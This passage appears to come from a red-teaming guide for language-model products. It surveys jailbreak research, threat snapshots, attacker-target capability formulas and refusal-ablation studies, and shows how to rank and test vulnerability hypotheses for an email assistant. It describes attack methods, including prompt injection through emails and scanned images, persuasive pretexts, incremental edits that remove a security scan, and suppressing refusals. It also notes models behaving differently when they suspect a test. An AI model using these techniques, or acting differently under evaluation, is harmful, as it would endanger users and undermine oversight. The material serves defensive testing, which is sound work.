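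These results fit the hypotheses but don't prove them, because the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

### How the explanations have aged

Researchers still use both ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on them, while noting that the reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood. The particular attacks are less effective now. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that it was harmful.

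Fixed disguises, such as encodings, split-up words and stock role-plays, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attacking model that used the target's replies to guide its search through many rewordings succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

Mismatched generalization predicts a weakness only where a model has capabilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Developers have probably extended the training to cover well-known tricks, so the failure of the old disguises doesn't refute the hypothesis. But a red team can then use it to explain an attack's failure as easily as its success. To make the hypothesis testable, the team has to state in advance which kind of input it thinks the safety training missed.

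Most of the attacks that still worked in Franco's study gave a plausible reason for the request, such as security training or writing a novel. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies pretexts like these under competing objectives because they strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful.

### When images get past a model that refuses text

One of Microsoft's cases shows how a new kind of input can open such a gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a vision-language model, which takes an image and text together and answers in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. The researchers attributed this to insufficient safety training but published no success rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

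Mismatched generalization is a plausible explanation. The model had learned to read words in images, but its refusal behaviour carried over poorly from typed text. If the email assistant can read scanned attachments, a team could predict that it will follow an instruction in a scan more often than the same instruction typed in an email. Similar rates over many attempts would count against the prediction.

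Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following users' instructions, which they warn may make a model easier to jailbreak. If so, a team can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

### Threat snapshots

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately from the rest of the agent to find out which are safer inside one. An agent's model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it everything it needs each time, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. A tester can therefore freeze an agent just before the call where an attack would take effect and replay only that call.

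Researchers use the term "threat snapshot" for a frozen moment in an AI agent's operation. The snapshot records what the agent does, how it reached that point and the full input the model would normally receive. It also specifies the attacker's goal, where the attacker's text enters the input, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, an AI legal assistant has just retrieved a court filing where an attacker has hidden instructions to email protected witness information to an outsider. The score depends on the address and contents of the email the model tries to send. The tester doesn't need to build a working search engine or mail server.

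A red team can use the same idea with its own target. For the email assistant, a snapshot might begin after the harness has added a stranger's message to the model's input. The team could then compare several models, or several system prompts, on the same message. It would still need other tests to learn whether the harness would block the email.

The researchers also suggest representing a longer attack as a chain of snapshots and treating the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, since an attacker may find other routes. For the chain itself, however, the lowest score is closer to an upper bound, because the whole sequence can't succeed more often than its hardest step.

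The benchmark has ten snapshots, including a travel planner that could pass on a phishing link and a code reviewer that could recommend malicious code. Each comes in three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and often more harmless material around the attack, and one in which the model also checks its own output.

Members of the public wrote the attacks while playing an online game, which assigned each player one of seven models, scored every attempt and ranked players on a leaderboard. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues resubmitted the successful ones to all seven models and kept the best 210. These scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released publicly. A team that tested only with the public set would get a much more reassuring result.

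### Which properties of a model predicted its security

The researchers ran the 210 attacks on 34 models, repeating each attack five times in each version of its snapshot. Size was a poor predictor of security. With reasoning off, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones in the same family, and were sometimes less secure. With reasoning on, size helped a little, mainly between the smallest models and the next size up. Price was also weakly related to security.

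Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, was more useful. Turning it on made most models more secure, but two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, became less secure. An earlier public competition had suggested the opposite, so the benefit isn't settled.

More capable models also tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The top-ranked models were all closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but not download them. The comparison with open models is uneven because companies often add filters to their closed models, whereas the researchers tested the open models without any.

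The ranking also changed with the type of task. A model that resisted attempts to extract its system prompt might do worse at ignoring instructions in a document. This is probably the most useful finding for a red team, because it means an overall security score can hide the weakness that matters for a particular product.

Bazinska and colleagues checked whether the results depended on their choice of snapshots. They wrote ten more that gave the attacker similar ways in but different goals, and used a language model to adapt the attacks. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. Changing the quality of the attacks mattered more than changing the snapshots. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attacks were fixed, so the results don't show how well a current model would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

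### Predicting success from the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) considers the attacker's ability as well as the target's. The researchers had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four automated methods. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that those models wouldn't refuse to take part. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

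Better exam scores went with more successful attacks, and most targets with better scores were harder to attack. The researchers converted the scores to log-odds, using logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then fitted a straight line for each target. The median line was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

If the attacker and target have equal scores, the part in brackets is zero and the formula predicts a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 62% should succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate is about 80%. The success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got at least one harmful answer in up to 25 tries, using the best of the four methods.

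A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of open models closely matched results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit. But the closed models were all more capable than every attacker, so this tested only the low end of the curve. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would suggest, and the researchers left the worst-fitting targets out of the median. They suspect that Meta gave these models unusually heavy safety training. The curve would predict too many successful attacks on such targets.

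Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than to its scores in science and technology. They suggest that jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion.

The formula also implies that people will become less effective as red teamers. The researchers assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam, which gives a predicted success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%. But an exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at deception, and people can invent methods that the four automated attacks don't use.

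### The capability gap in newer models

Results from 2026 support the theory's claims about attackers better than its claims about targets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in 100 simulated scenarios. A group of 16 AI agents that shared notes tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that normally surround the company's Gemini models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted the first 150 attempts.

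| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% |

The stronger attacker did better against every target. Even Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to its own attacks fell to 66% when the attacker had its full budget of 320 attempts. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Argon was especially good at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task. Successful injections in earlier studies had used the same approach.

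Among the tested models from different companies, capability was a poor guide to how well a model resisted injected instructions. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22%. Yet the Gemini model resisted the weaker attacker in 76% of scenarios, while GLM-5.3 did so in only 8%. How a company trains its model to handle injected instructions probably matters more than the model's general ability.

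These results don't test the formula, because the experiments concern prompt injection instead of jailbreaks, allow many more attempts and use a different measure of capability. They also don't settle the forecast about human red teamers. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks for other models, and someone attacking the new ones directly might succeed more often.

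An attacker's general ability can also be a poor guide to how often it will succeed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the faithfulness of models' answers and found that the small Phi-3.5-mini succeeded in 13% of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, while the much larger Qwen2-72B succeeded in 7%. Developers can also train a model specifically to attack, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes, and an exam score wouldn't reflect that training. Panfilov and colleagues had named such specialised attackers as a possible blind spot.

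Headline success rates are also hard to compare with the formula's predictions. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tests four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets and reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. That equals 68 of the 70 harmful requests, which suggests that a request counted as a success if any attacker succeeded against any target. The success rate for a particular pair could be far lower.

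A red team can use the capability gap to decide how strong its attacking model needs to be. If a weak attacker fails, the team learns little about what a stronger one would do. But the formula gives one figure for the whole target, so the team can't use it to decide where to attack.

### Predictions from a model's internal structure

A model's architecture may hint at where its safety training is fragile. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, known as experts. If only a few experts handle refusals, an attack that changes the router's choices might bypass them.

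*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that were often active when a model refused a harmful request but not when a jailbreak disguised the same request. In a Qwen3 model with 6,144 experts, switching off 12 of them reduced the refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%, while switching off 15 experts chosen by a simpler method reduced it by only 7 percentage points. In three other models, switching off between two and five experts reduced the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points.

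The same study compared the Qwen3 model with a dense relative. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48 points in the mixture-of-experts model and by 28 in the dense one. The mixture-of-experts design may not explain the gap, because that model also used only about 3 billion parameters at once, compared with 32 billion in the dense one.

Later work, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026), concludes that refusal is spread unevenly through the model and has no single control, which complicates the idea that a few safety experts control it. The researchers suppressed refusals in three open models by altering their internal signals. Altering a whole layer's signal made the models answer 65% to 95% of harmful requests. A signal from one well-chosen expert achieved 78% of that effect on average, but only 54% when it had to be applied at the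 place that worked best for the whole layer. Experts that were unusually active on harmful requests weren't reliably the ones whose signals controlled refusal.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts to repair such a model. Ordinary safety training could teach the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refused them, while leaving the experts that had caused the failure unchanged. The improvement collapsed when the researchers restored the original routes. Training the weak experts directly made the models resist nearly all the single-message jailbreaks tested.

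A team whose target has just received new safety training could therefore hypothesise that known jailbreaks will fail but new ones that take a different route through the network will still work. If the team has the weights, it can test this by examining the routing. Otherwise, it can compare known attacks with unfamiliar ones, but a difference wouldn't prove that routing was the cause, because a dense model can also learn to recognise only familiar attacks.

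These findings are of limited use to most red teams. An attacker who can only send text can't switch experts off, and the experiments used fairly small open models. Many leading models now use this design, so knowing that a target has it does little to distinguish it from other models.

### Building a behavioural profile

General properties predict little about a particular model, so a team also needs to observe its own target. It can spend a few hours sending small sets of inputs that differ in one respect and recording how the responses change. The team can then write a behavioural profile, a short description of the conditions under which the target behaves differently.

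Franco's results show how much such profiles can differ, even among models from one company. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Same test, counting only requests that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
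| Same test, counting only requests that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 appeared to resist the search much better than Opus 4.8, but mainly because it more often gave no reply. When it did reply, the two were about equally vulnerable. The models differed in their resistance to persuasion whether or not unanswered requests were counted. A team should therefore record silence, refusal, partial help and full compliance separately. It should also read the whole answer, since some replies in the study began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

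The models were also weak on different subjects. Across the two tests, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A team that tested all three with the attacks that worked best on Opus 4.8 would miss Fable 5.1's most serious weakness.

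To test whether the email assistant follows injected instructions at all, the team can use harmless probes, such as an instruction in a stranger's email to add an invented reference number to the summary. A model may refuse a dangerous action because it recognises the danger, even though it would follow other injected instructions. For a similar reason, Kurakin and colleagues chose attack goals that weren't necessarily harmful.

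Suppose the team tries two versions of each probe, 20 times each:

| Comparison | First version followed | Second version followed | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the message, or in a scanned attachment | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 | The model resists instructions in images less well |
| As an order, or as a step in the user's task | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | The model obeys text that seems to help with the task |
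| In English, or in Welsh | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None |

The team now has two hypotheses that it couldn't have drawn from its diagram. It can combine them with what it knows about the harness, for example by asking whether a scanned invoice could make the assistant send a document. The assistant may still refuse that more serious action, so the team can't conclude from the profile alone that the attack would work.

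The team should clear any saved notes after each attempt, so that early probes don't affect later ones.

There is some evidence that learning about a particular target helps an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Argon had no saved strategies, the target resisted in 35% of scenarios. When Argon could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios, resistance fell to 5%. Strategies developed on an older Gemini model barely helped, leaving resistance at 34%. This was a long automated campaign, with up to 150 attempts per scenario, so a few hours of probing would probably help less.

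### Chance, updates and models that suspect a test

A short round of probing can mislead. If the assistant follows a certain kind of instruction one time in ten, 20 attempts will all fail about 12% of the time. A team that makes many comparisons will also see some large differences by chance. *AMT-X* (2026), a study of multi-message jailbreaks, spread 42 attack runs across six models and seven types of harm, so each model had at most seven results. The paper advises treating its breakdowns by model as descriptive because the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. A red team should likewise treat its profile as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests.

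Wei and colleagues reduced random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero for their main tests, then checked that the best attacks still worked at a higher temperature. A team testing a finished product often can't change the temperature, and the product's users won't have it at zero either, so repeating each probe is usually better.

Updates can make a profile out of date. Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days to limit this problem. In Franco's study, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Yet when the attacker searched through rewordings of requests that endangered children, the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The attacking model also changed between rounds, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. However, that change is unlikely to explain why one weakness grew while another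 shrank. The team should repeat at least some of its probing whenever the model changes, including tests that the old version passed.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a suspicious model is more careful, the profile will make the target look safer than it is. Repeating the tests won't correct the error, because every attempt may raise the same suspicion.

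The team can make its probes look more like ordinary use. For the email assistant, it could place them in a realistic mailbox with other messages and have the user ask for a normal summary. It can then compare the results with those from an obvious test. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction more often in the realistic mailbox, it may have suspected the obvious test, but the extra messages may also have made the instruction harder to notice. If the rates are the same, the model may have suspected a test in both cases or in neither. Where the team can read the model's reasoning, it can look for remarks about being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

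## Stating hypotheses, ranking them and choosing attacks

A red team that has drawn a diagram, scanned the code and probed the model may have dozens of suspicions and time to test only a few. Before choosing among them, it has to turn each into a statement that a test could contradict.

### The parts of a usable hypothesis

Besides its mechanism, enabling condition and falsifier, a usable vulnerability hypothesis needs a predicted outcome, the harmful action that the testers expect to see.

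*Agent Hacks Agents* describes AHA, a system in which AI agents write hypotheses of this kind about coding agents and then test them. In one example, the mechanism is that the coding agent accepts a user's claim of ownership without proof. The enabling condition is that nothing else checks the user's permission for a privileged action, such as changing a protected file. The predicted outcome is that the agent takes the action, and the falsifier is that it verifies ownership first. Eight tests supported this hypothesis and none counted against it.

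A team that records only the text of a successful attack will struggle to tell why if the attack later fails. The owner may have fixed the weakness, or the old wording may not suit the new version of the system. If the team also recorded the condition that made the attack possible, it can check whether that condition still holds. Naming the outcome in advance helps keep testers from counting any strange reply as a success.

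AHA settles on each hypothesis before it writes the attack, so it can't make up an explanation to fit the result. Without the falsifier, AHA's success rate on new test cases fell in all six combinations of scenario and coding agent, from an average of 47% to 34%. AHA had only one attack per case, so the drop suggests that falsifiers helped it find explanations that held up on new cases. But AI agents wrote these hypotheses, and people might benefit more or less from the same discipline.

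### Rewriting a vague worry

"The email assistant might be vulnerable to prompt injection" is too vague to test. It identifies neither an entry point nor a harm, and no result could contradict it, because some untried wording might always work. The team could rewrite the worry as follows:

| Part | Hypothesis about incoming mail |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The model treats instructions in a stranger's email as steps in the user's task |
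| Enabling condition | The harness sends mail to outside addresses without asking the user |
| Predicted outcome | When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant sends a harmless test document to the testers' outside account in at least one attempt in ten |
| Falsifier | The harness holds the message for approval, or 20 attempts with varied wording all fail |

The two falsifiers differ in strength. If the harness holds every outside message for approval, the hypothesis is wrong, however the model behaves. Twenty failed attempts are weaker evidence, and the team couldn't say how much they counted against the hypothesis without a predicted success rate.

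The team should also split up worries that combine several weaknesses. "The assistant leaks company documents" could refer to the mail attack or to a file search that ignores permissions and shows employees files they aren't allowed to open. An approval step for outgoing mail would stop the mail attack but not fix the file search, so each weakness needs its own hypothesis.

### Letting the enabling condition choose the attack

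Once the team has written down the enabling condition, it has few decisions left about the type of attack, because the condition largely determines where the attack must enter and who could carry it out.

| Enabling condition | Type of attack | Entry point | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search ignores users' permissions | An ordinary request for a forbidden file | Chat window | An employee's account |
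| The harness sends outside mail without approval | Indirect prompt injection | Incoming email | Any email account |
| Nothing filters the model's replies | Jailbreak, such as a role-play | Chat window | A user's account |
| The harness checks each action separately | Several harmless-looking requests that add up to harm | A long conversation | A user's account |
| The owner retrains the model on conversations | Planting false training data | Conversations the owner keeps | A user's account and time |

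The file-search attack needs no clever wording. An employee asks for a salary list, and the team checks whether the assistant returns it. Trying a collection of jailbreaks would instead test whether the model refuses, but the fault is in the software that retrieves the file.

An example from *Agent Hacks Agents* illustrates the fourth row. An attacker asks a coding agent for six routine edits to a configuration file. Each edit looks harmless, but together they remove a security scan from the software's build process. Testers who sent each message in a fresh conversation would miss this failure.

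For the mail hypothesis, testers might read the harness's code to confirm that it has no approval step, but they should then attack only by sending email, as a stranger would.

### From a risk scenario to a specific input

Steps 6 to 8 of Japan AISI's guide explain how to turn a general concern into the text that testers enter.

In step 6, the team writes risk scenarios, which state where a threat might arise and what damage could follow. It reviews how information flows, lists the data worth protecting and brainstorms with people from outside the red team. The attack planner describes possible attacks, data scientists and IT staff judge whether they are feasible, and managers estimate the damage to the business. In one of the guide's examples, a system looks up answers in an internal database, and one member's confidential information ends up in a reply to another member.

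In step 7, the team turns each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios, each specifying the environment, the access point and the combination of techniques. Japan AISI divides an attack into three stages: getting harmful input to the model, making the model produce harmful output, and getting that output past any later checks. In the database example, the testers check whether the database holds more personal information than it needs. They then pose as a member and try to make the model reveal someone else's details. Finally, they see whether the reply reaches them or a filter stops it.

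The team first confirms that the attack scenarios raise no ethical, legal or social problems, then chooses which ones to run based on its time and budget. If it decides not to run a high-risk scenario, it still records that scenario in its report.

In the first of Step 8's three parts, testers try a wide range of known attacks on the model, whatever the scenario, because many scenarios depend on the same techniques. For example, an attacker may need to override the system prompt both to extract dangerous information and to make the model write a destructive command. Automated tools can run these attacks quickly, but many of the successes they report aren't real, so experts need to check them.

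The testers then decide what the model in their particular target would have to output to cause harm in the next part of the system, and design an input to produce that output. Lastly, they run the attack on the whole system and adjust it according to the results.

For the mail hypothesis, the harm is that a company document arrives in a stranger's inbox. For that to happen, the harness must receive a request from the model to email the document to the stranger. The model must first run a file search to find the document, so the injected email has to give it a plausible reason to search for the document and another to send it. A tester who started from a popular injection might get the assistant to add a strange sentence to its summary and never notice that the real attack needs a search.

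### How the Japanese exercise ranked its scenarios

Japan AISI tried the procedure on a chatbot that answers questions using a company's documents. According to the guide's annex, the testers wrote seven risk scenarios and rated each for feasibility and impact. The suggested scoring gives each rating 3 points for high, 2 for medium or 1 for low, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low.

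The testers went ahead with six of the seven scenarios, so the ranking did little to narrow the list. They left out the scenario in which users read documents without permission. They had first rated its feasibility as medium to high, but lowered the rating because nobody managed access rights in that environment, so users had no restrictions to get around. On a system with restricted files, the same scenario might deserve to rank first.

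The scoring also allowed some judgement. High impact and low feasibility add up to 4, which is medium, but the testers rated this scenario medium to low and dropped it. Japan AISI presents the scoring as an example and encourages organisations to use their own.

### Ranking by probability, severity and cost

The Japanese score has no term for the cost of a test, although the team considers time and budget later. The 1970s testers took account of how easy a flaw would be to exploit, along with its probability and the control it would give. A team testing a language model can put the cost directly into the score, because it may need many attempts to learn anything:

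score = probability × severity ÷ attempts needed

The probability is the team's estimate that the hypothesis is true. Severity runs from 1 to 10, and the attempts are the number the team thinks it needs for a fair test. For the email assistant, the team might write:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Severity | Attempts needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search ignores permissions | 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 0.60 |
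| Incoming mail steers the send tool | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Role-play yields harmful text | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 0.12 |

With a budget of 24 attempts, the team can test the first two hypotheses. The mail weakness is more severe than the file-search weakness and more likely to exist, but testing it takes five times as many attempts. Permission checks usually behave the same way every time, so a few requests for different files should show whether the file-search weakness exists. Role-play comes last even though the team thinks it will probably work, because the text it produces would do little damage in an email product.

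The team can stop a test as soon as the attack succeeds. If the assistant sends out the test document on the sixth attempt, the team has 14 attempts left and can test role-play after all. The team might still repeat the successful attack a few times to estimate how often it works.

A quick check of the enabling condition can save more attempts. If one harmless message shows that the harness requires approval, the team can drop the mail hypothesis after one attempt instead of 20.

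### What a run of failures teaches

Suppose all 20 mail attempts fail. Let p be the team's starting probability that the hypothesis is true, and q the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is true. If the attempts are independent and a false hypothesis never produces a success, Bayes' rule gives the new probability after n failures:

new probability = p(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The team started with p = 0.40. If q is 0.1, meaning that each attempt would have a 10% chance of exposing the weakness if the hypothesis were true, a true hypothesis would produce 20 failures in a row about 12% of the time. Those failures lower the probability to about 0.075, and the team can reasonably move on. But if q is 0.02, a true hypothesis would produce 20 failures in a row 67% of the time, so the probability falls only to about 0.31. The team would need about 104 failures in a row to lower it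 to 0.075.

For the file search, by contrast, four failed requests would cut the probability of a flaw from 0.30 to about 0.03, even if each request had only a 50% chance of exposing it.

A weakness that appears in one attempt in fifty can still be serious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. After 20 failed attempts, the team may have good reason to test something else next, but it shouldn't tell the owner that the assistant is safe without an approval step.

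The calculation also assumes that the team's attacks are good enough to expose the weakness. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attacks. He accepts that such attacks have become much harder, but warns that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. He wouldn't recommend deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

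### Where the starting numbers come from

The team needs to estimate both p and q, which are easy to confuse. An attack may work on only 1% of attempts even when the target definitely has the weakness, so a published success rate of 1% per attempt doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the target has it.

To estimate p, the team can check how often similar systems had the same weakness. AHA found weaknesses based on false claims of authorisation in 15 of 18 combinations of scenario, model and coding agent, but weaknesses based on fictional framing in only 2. A team testing a coding agent might therefore start with a higher p for false authorisation than for fictional framing. These counts depend on where AHA looked, so they are better for comparing hypotheses than for setting an exact p.

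The team's own behavioural profile is probably the best source for q. If the model followed a harmless instruction in 7 of 20 emails, the team might guess that it would follow a harmful one less often, perhaps one time in ten. Published tests can serve as a check, but results vary greatly with the entry point. Anthropic used a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Against Fable 5.1, the rate was 4.1% when the model controlled a graphical screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for the older Claude Opus 4.6: none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when the model controlled a screen.

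The email assistant calls tools rather than controlling a screen, so the tool-use figure is the closest match. The team still shouldn't set q to zero, because the benchmark uses attacks that people wrote for other models, and a tester can tailor an email to the assistant. Success rates also vary by model. Attacks on the best competing model in Anthropic's comparison succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most of the others did so between 24% and 53% of the time.

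Even figures for the same model can change. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's September figure was 4.8%, but by then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had changed the test so that another model answered some requests. A team that copied either number to the first decimal place would overstate what it knew.

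Judging whether an attack succeeded adds another source of error, especially for the role-play hypothesis. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. One of the three models had often just translated the request back into English. The mail test avoids this problem because the tester only has to check whether the document arrived in the outside account.

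### How errors change the order

The team should recalculate the scores with other plausible numbers before it relies on the order. If five attempts were enough to test the mail hypothesis, its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.80 and it would rank first. If the probability of the file-search flaw were 0.1, its score would fall to 0.20, level with mail. Errors of this size are ordinary in estimates from a planning meeting.

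Severity scores are no more certain. The team scores data theft 10 and harmful text 2, treating the theft as exactly five times as bad, but nobody has measured that ratio. If the team raised the severity of role-play to 4, that hypothesis would score 0.24 and rank above mail. The team would then spend 14 attempts on file search and role-play and have only ten left for the most damaging weakness on the list.

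The formula also gives low scores to severe weaknesses that rarely appear. If the mail attack works one time in fifty, a test as thorough as the original takes about 104 attempts. The score drops to about 0.04, and the hypothesis goes to the bottom of the list because it is hard to test, although the damage would be the same. The team could set aside part of its budget for such cases. It could also recommend an approval step without further testing, since that step would block the attack at any success rate.

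File search keeps its rank under most of these changes, so the team can test it first with some confidence. If the ranking is wrong, the team will have lost only four attempts. Mail and role-play score so closely that a small disagreement about the numbers would reverse their order, so the team should discuss the choice between them rather than let a difference in the second decimal place decide it.

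### Why attempts are rarely independent

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attack with a 1% success rate would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or when some requests are harder than others.

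Published prompt injection results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Schneier quotes the GPT-5.6 Sol figures below, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
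| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that cases differ widely in ways an average doesn't show. If an attack always works on five of 100 test cases and never works on the rest, its success rate is 5% after one attempt per case and still 5% after a thousand. Real results fall between this extreme and full independence. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found one group of harmful requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a large share that never succeeded in 100 attempts.

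Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by giving each request its own success rate. They assume these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the overall success rate is then approximately 1 − C × N^(−α), where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. The smaller α is, the more requests have success rates close to zero and the more slowly extra attempts help. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But a single Beta distribution didn't fit the results in *Depth, Not Breadth*, because so many requests never succeeded, so a team should be careful about using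 the formula on a new kind of attack.

The same problem affects the mail test. Suppose half of the possible wordings work 20% of the time and the other half never work. The average chance is still 10%. If the team picks one wording and sends it 20 times, 20 failures reduce the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.40 to about 0.25, because the team may have picked a useless wording. With five wordings sent four times each, the probability falls to about 0.10. With 20 different wordings, it falls to about 0.075, as in the original calculation. The wordings also have to be substantially different, since 20 versions of the same fake invoice may all fail for the same reason.

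Repeating a wording is still useful, and Japan AISI recommends it because a model's behaviour is partly random. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old open model, with 50 undisguised harmful requests. It complied with none of them when each was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, their language-model judge marked at least one reply as a success for half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated. Sending several wordings a few times each is a reasonable compromise.

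The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna, another old open model. An attack that rewrites the request led one that uses a fictional story by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points when each was limited to five replies per request. They had also reduced how many separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change. If the red team plans to send 20 emails, it should choose the wordings most likely to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, which may not be the ones that did best on a single try.

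## Testing hypotheses and revising the model

An attack can succeed for a reason other than the one hypothesised, and it can fail because the team worded it badly or because it never reached the model, so neither result settles on its own whether the hypothesis is right. AHA, the system from *Agent Hacks Agents* in which AI agents test written hypotheses about coding agents, has explicit rules for telling these cases apart. Its developers also checked whether the hypotheses that survived still worked on new cases and other targets, and whether they pointed to useful repairs.

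### One round of testing

AHA divides each round among several AI agents that run on the same model. A coordinating agent picks a test case and decides whether to look for a new mechanism, study a known one further, try a known one on a different kind of harm, or recheck a doubtful one. When the goal is a new mechanism, the agent that writes the hypothesis sees only how many mechanisms AHA has found and which categories it has broken. It would be more likely to repeat the old hypotheses if it could read them.

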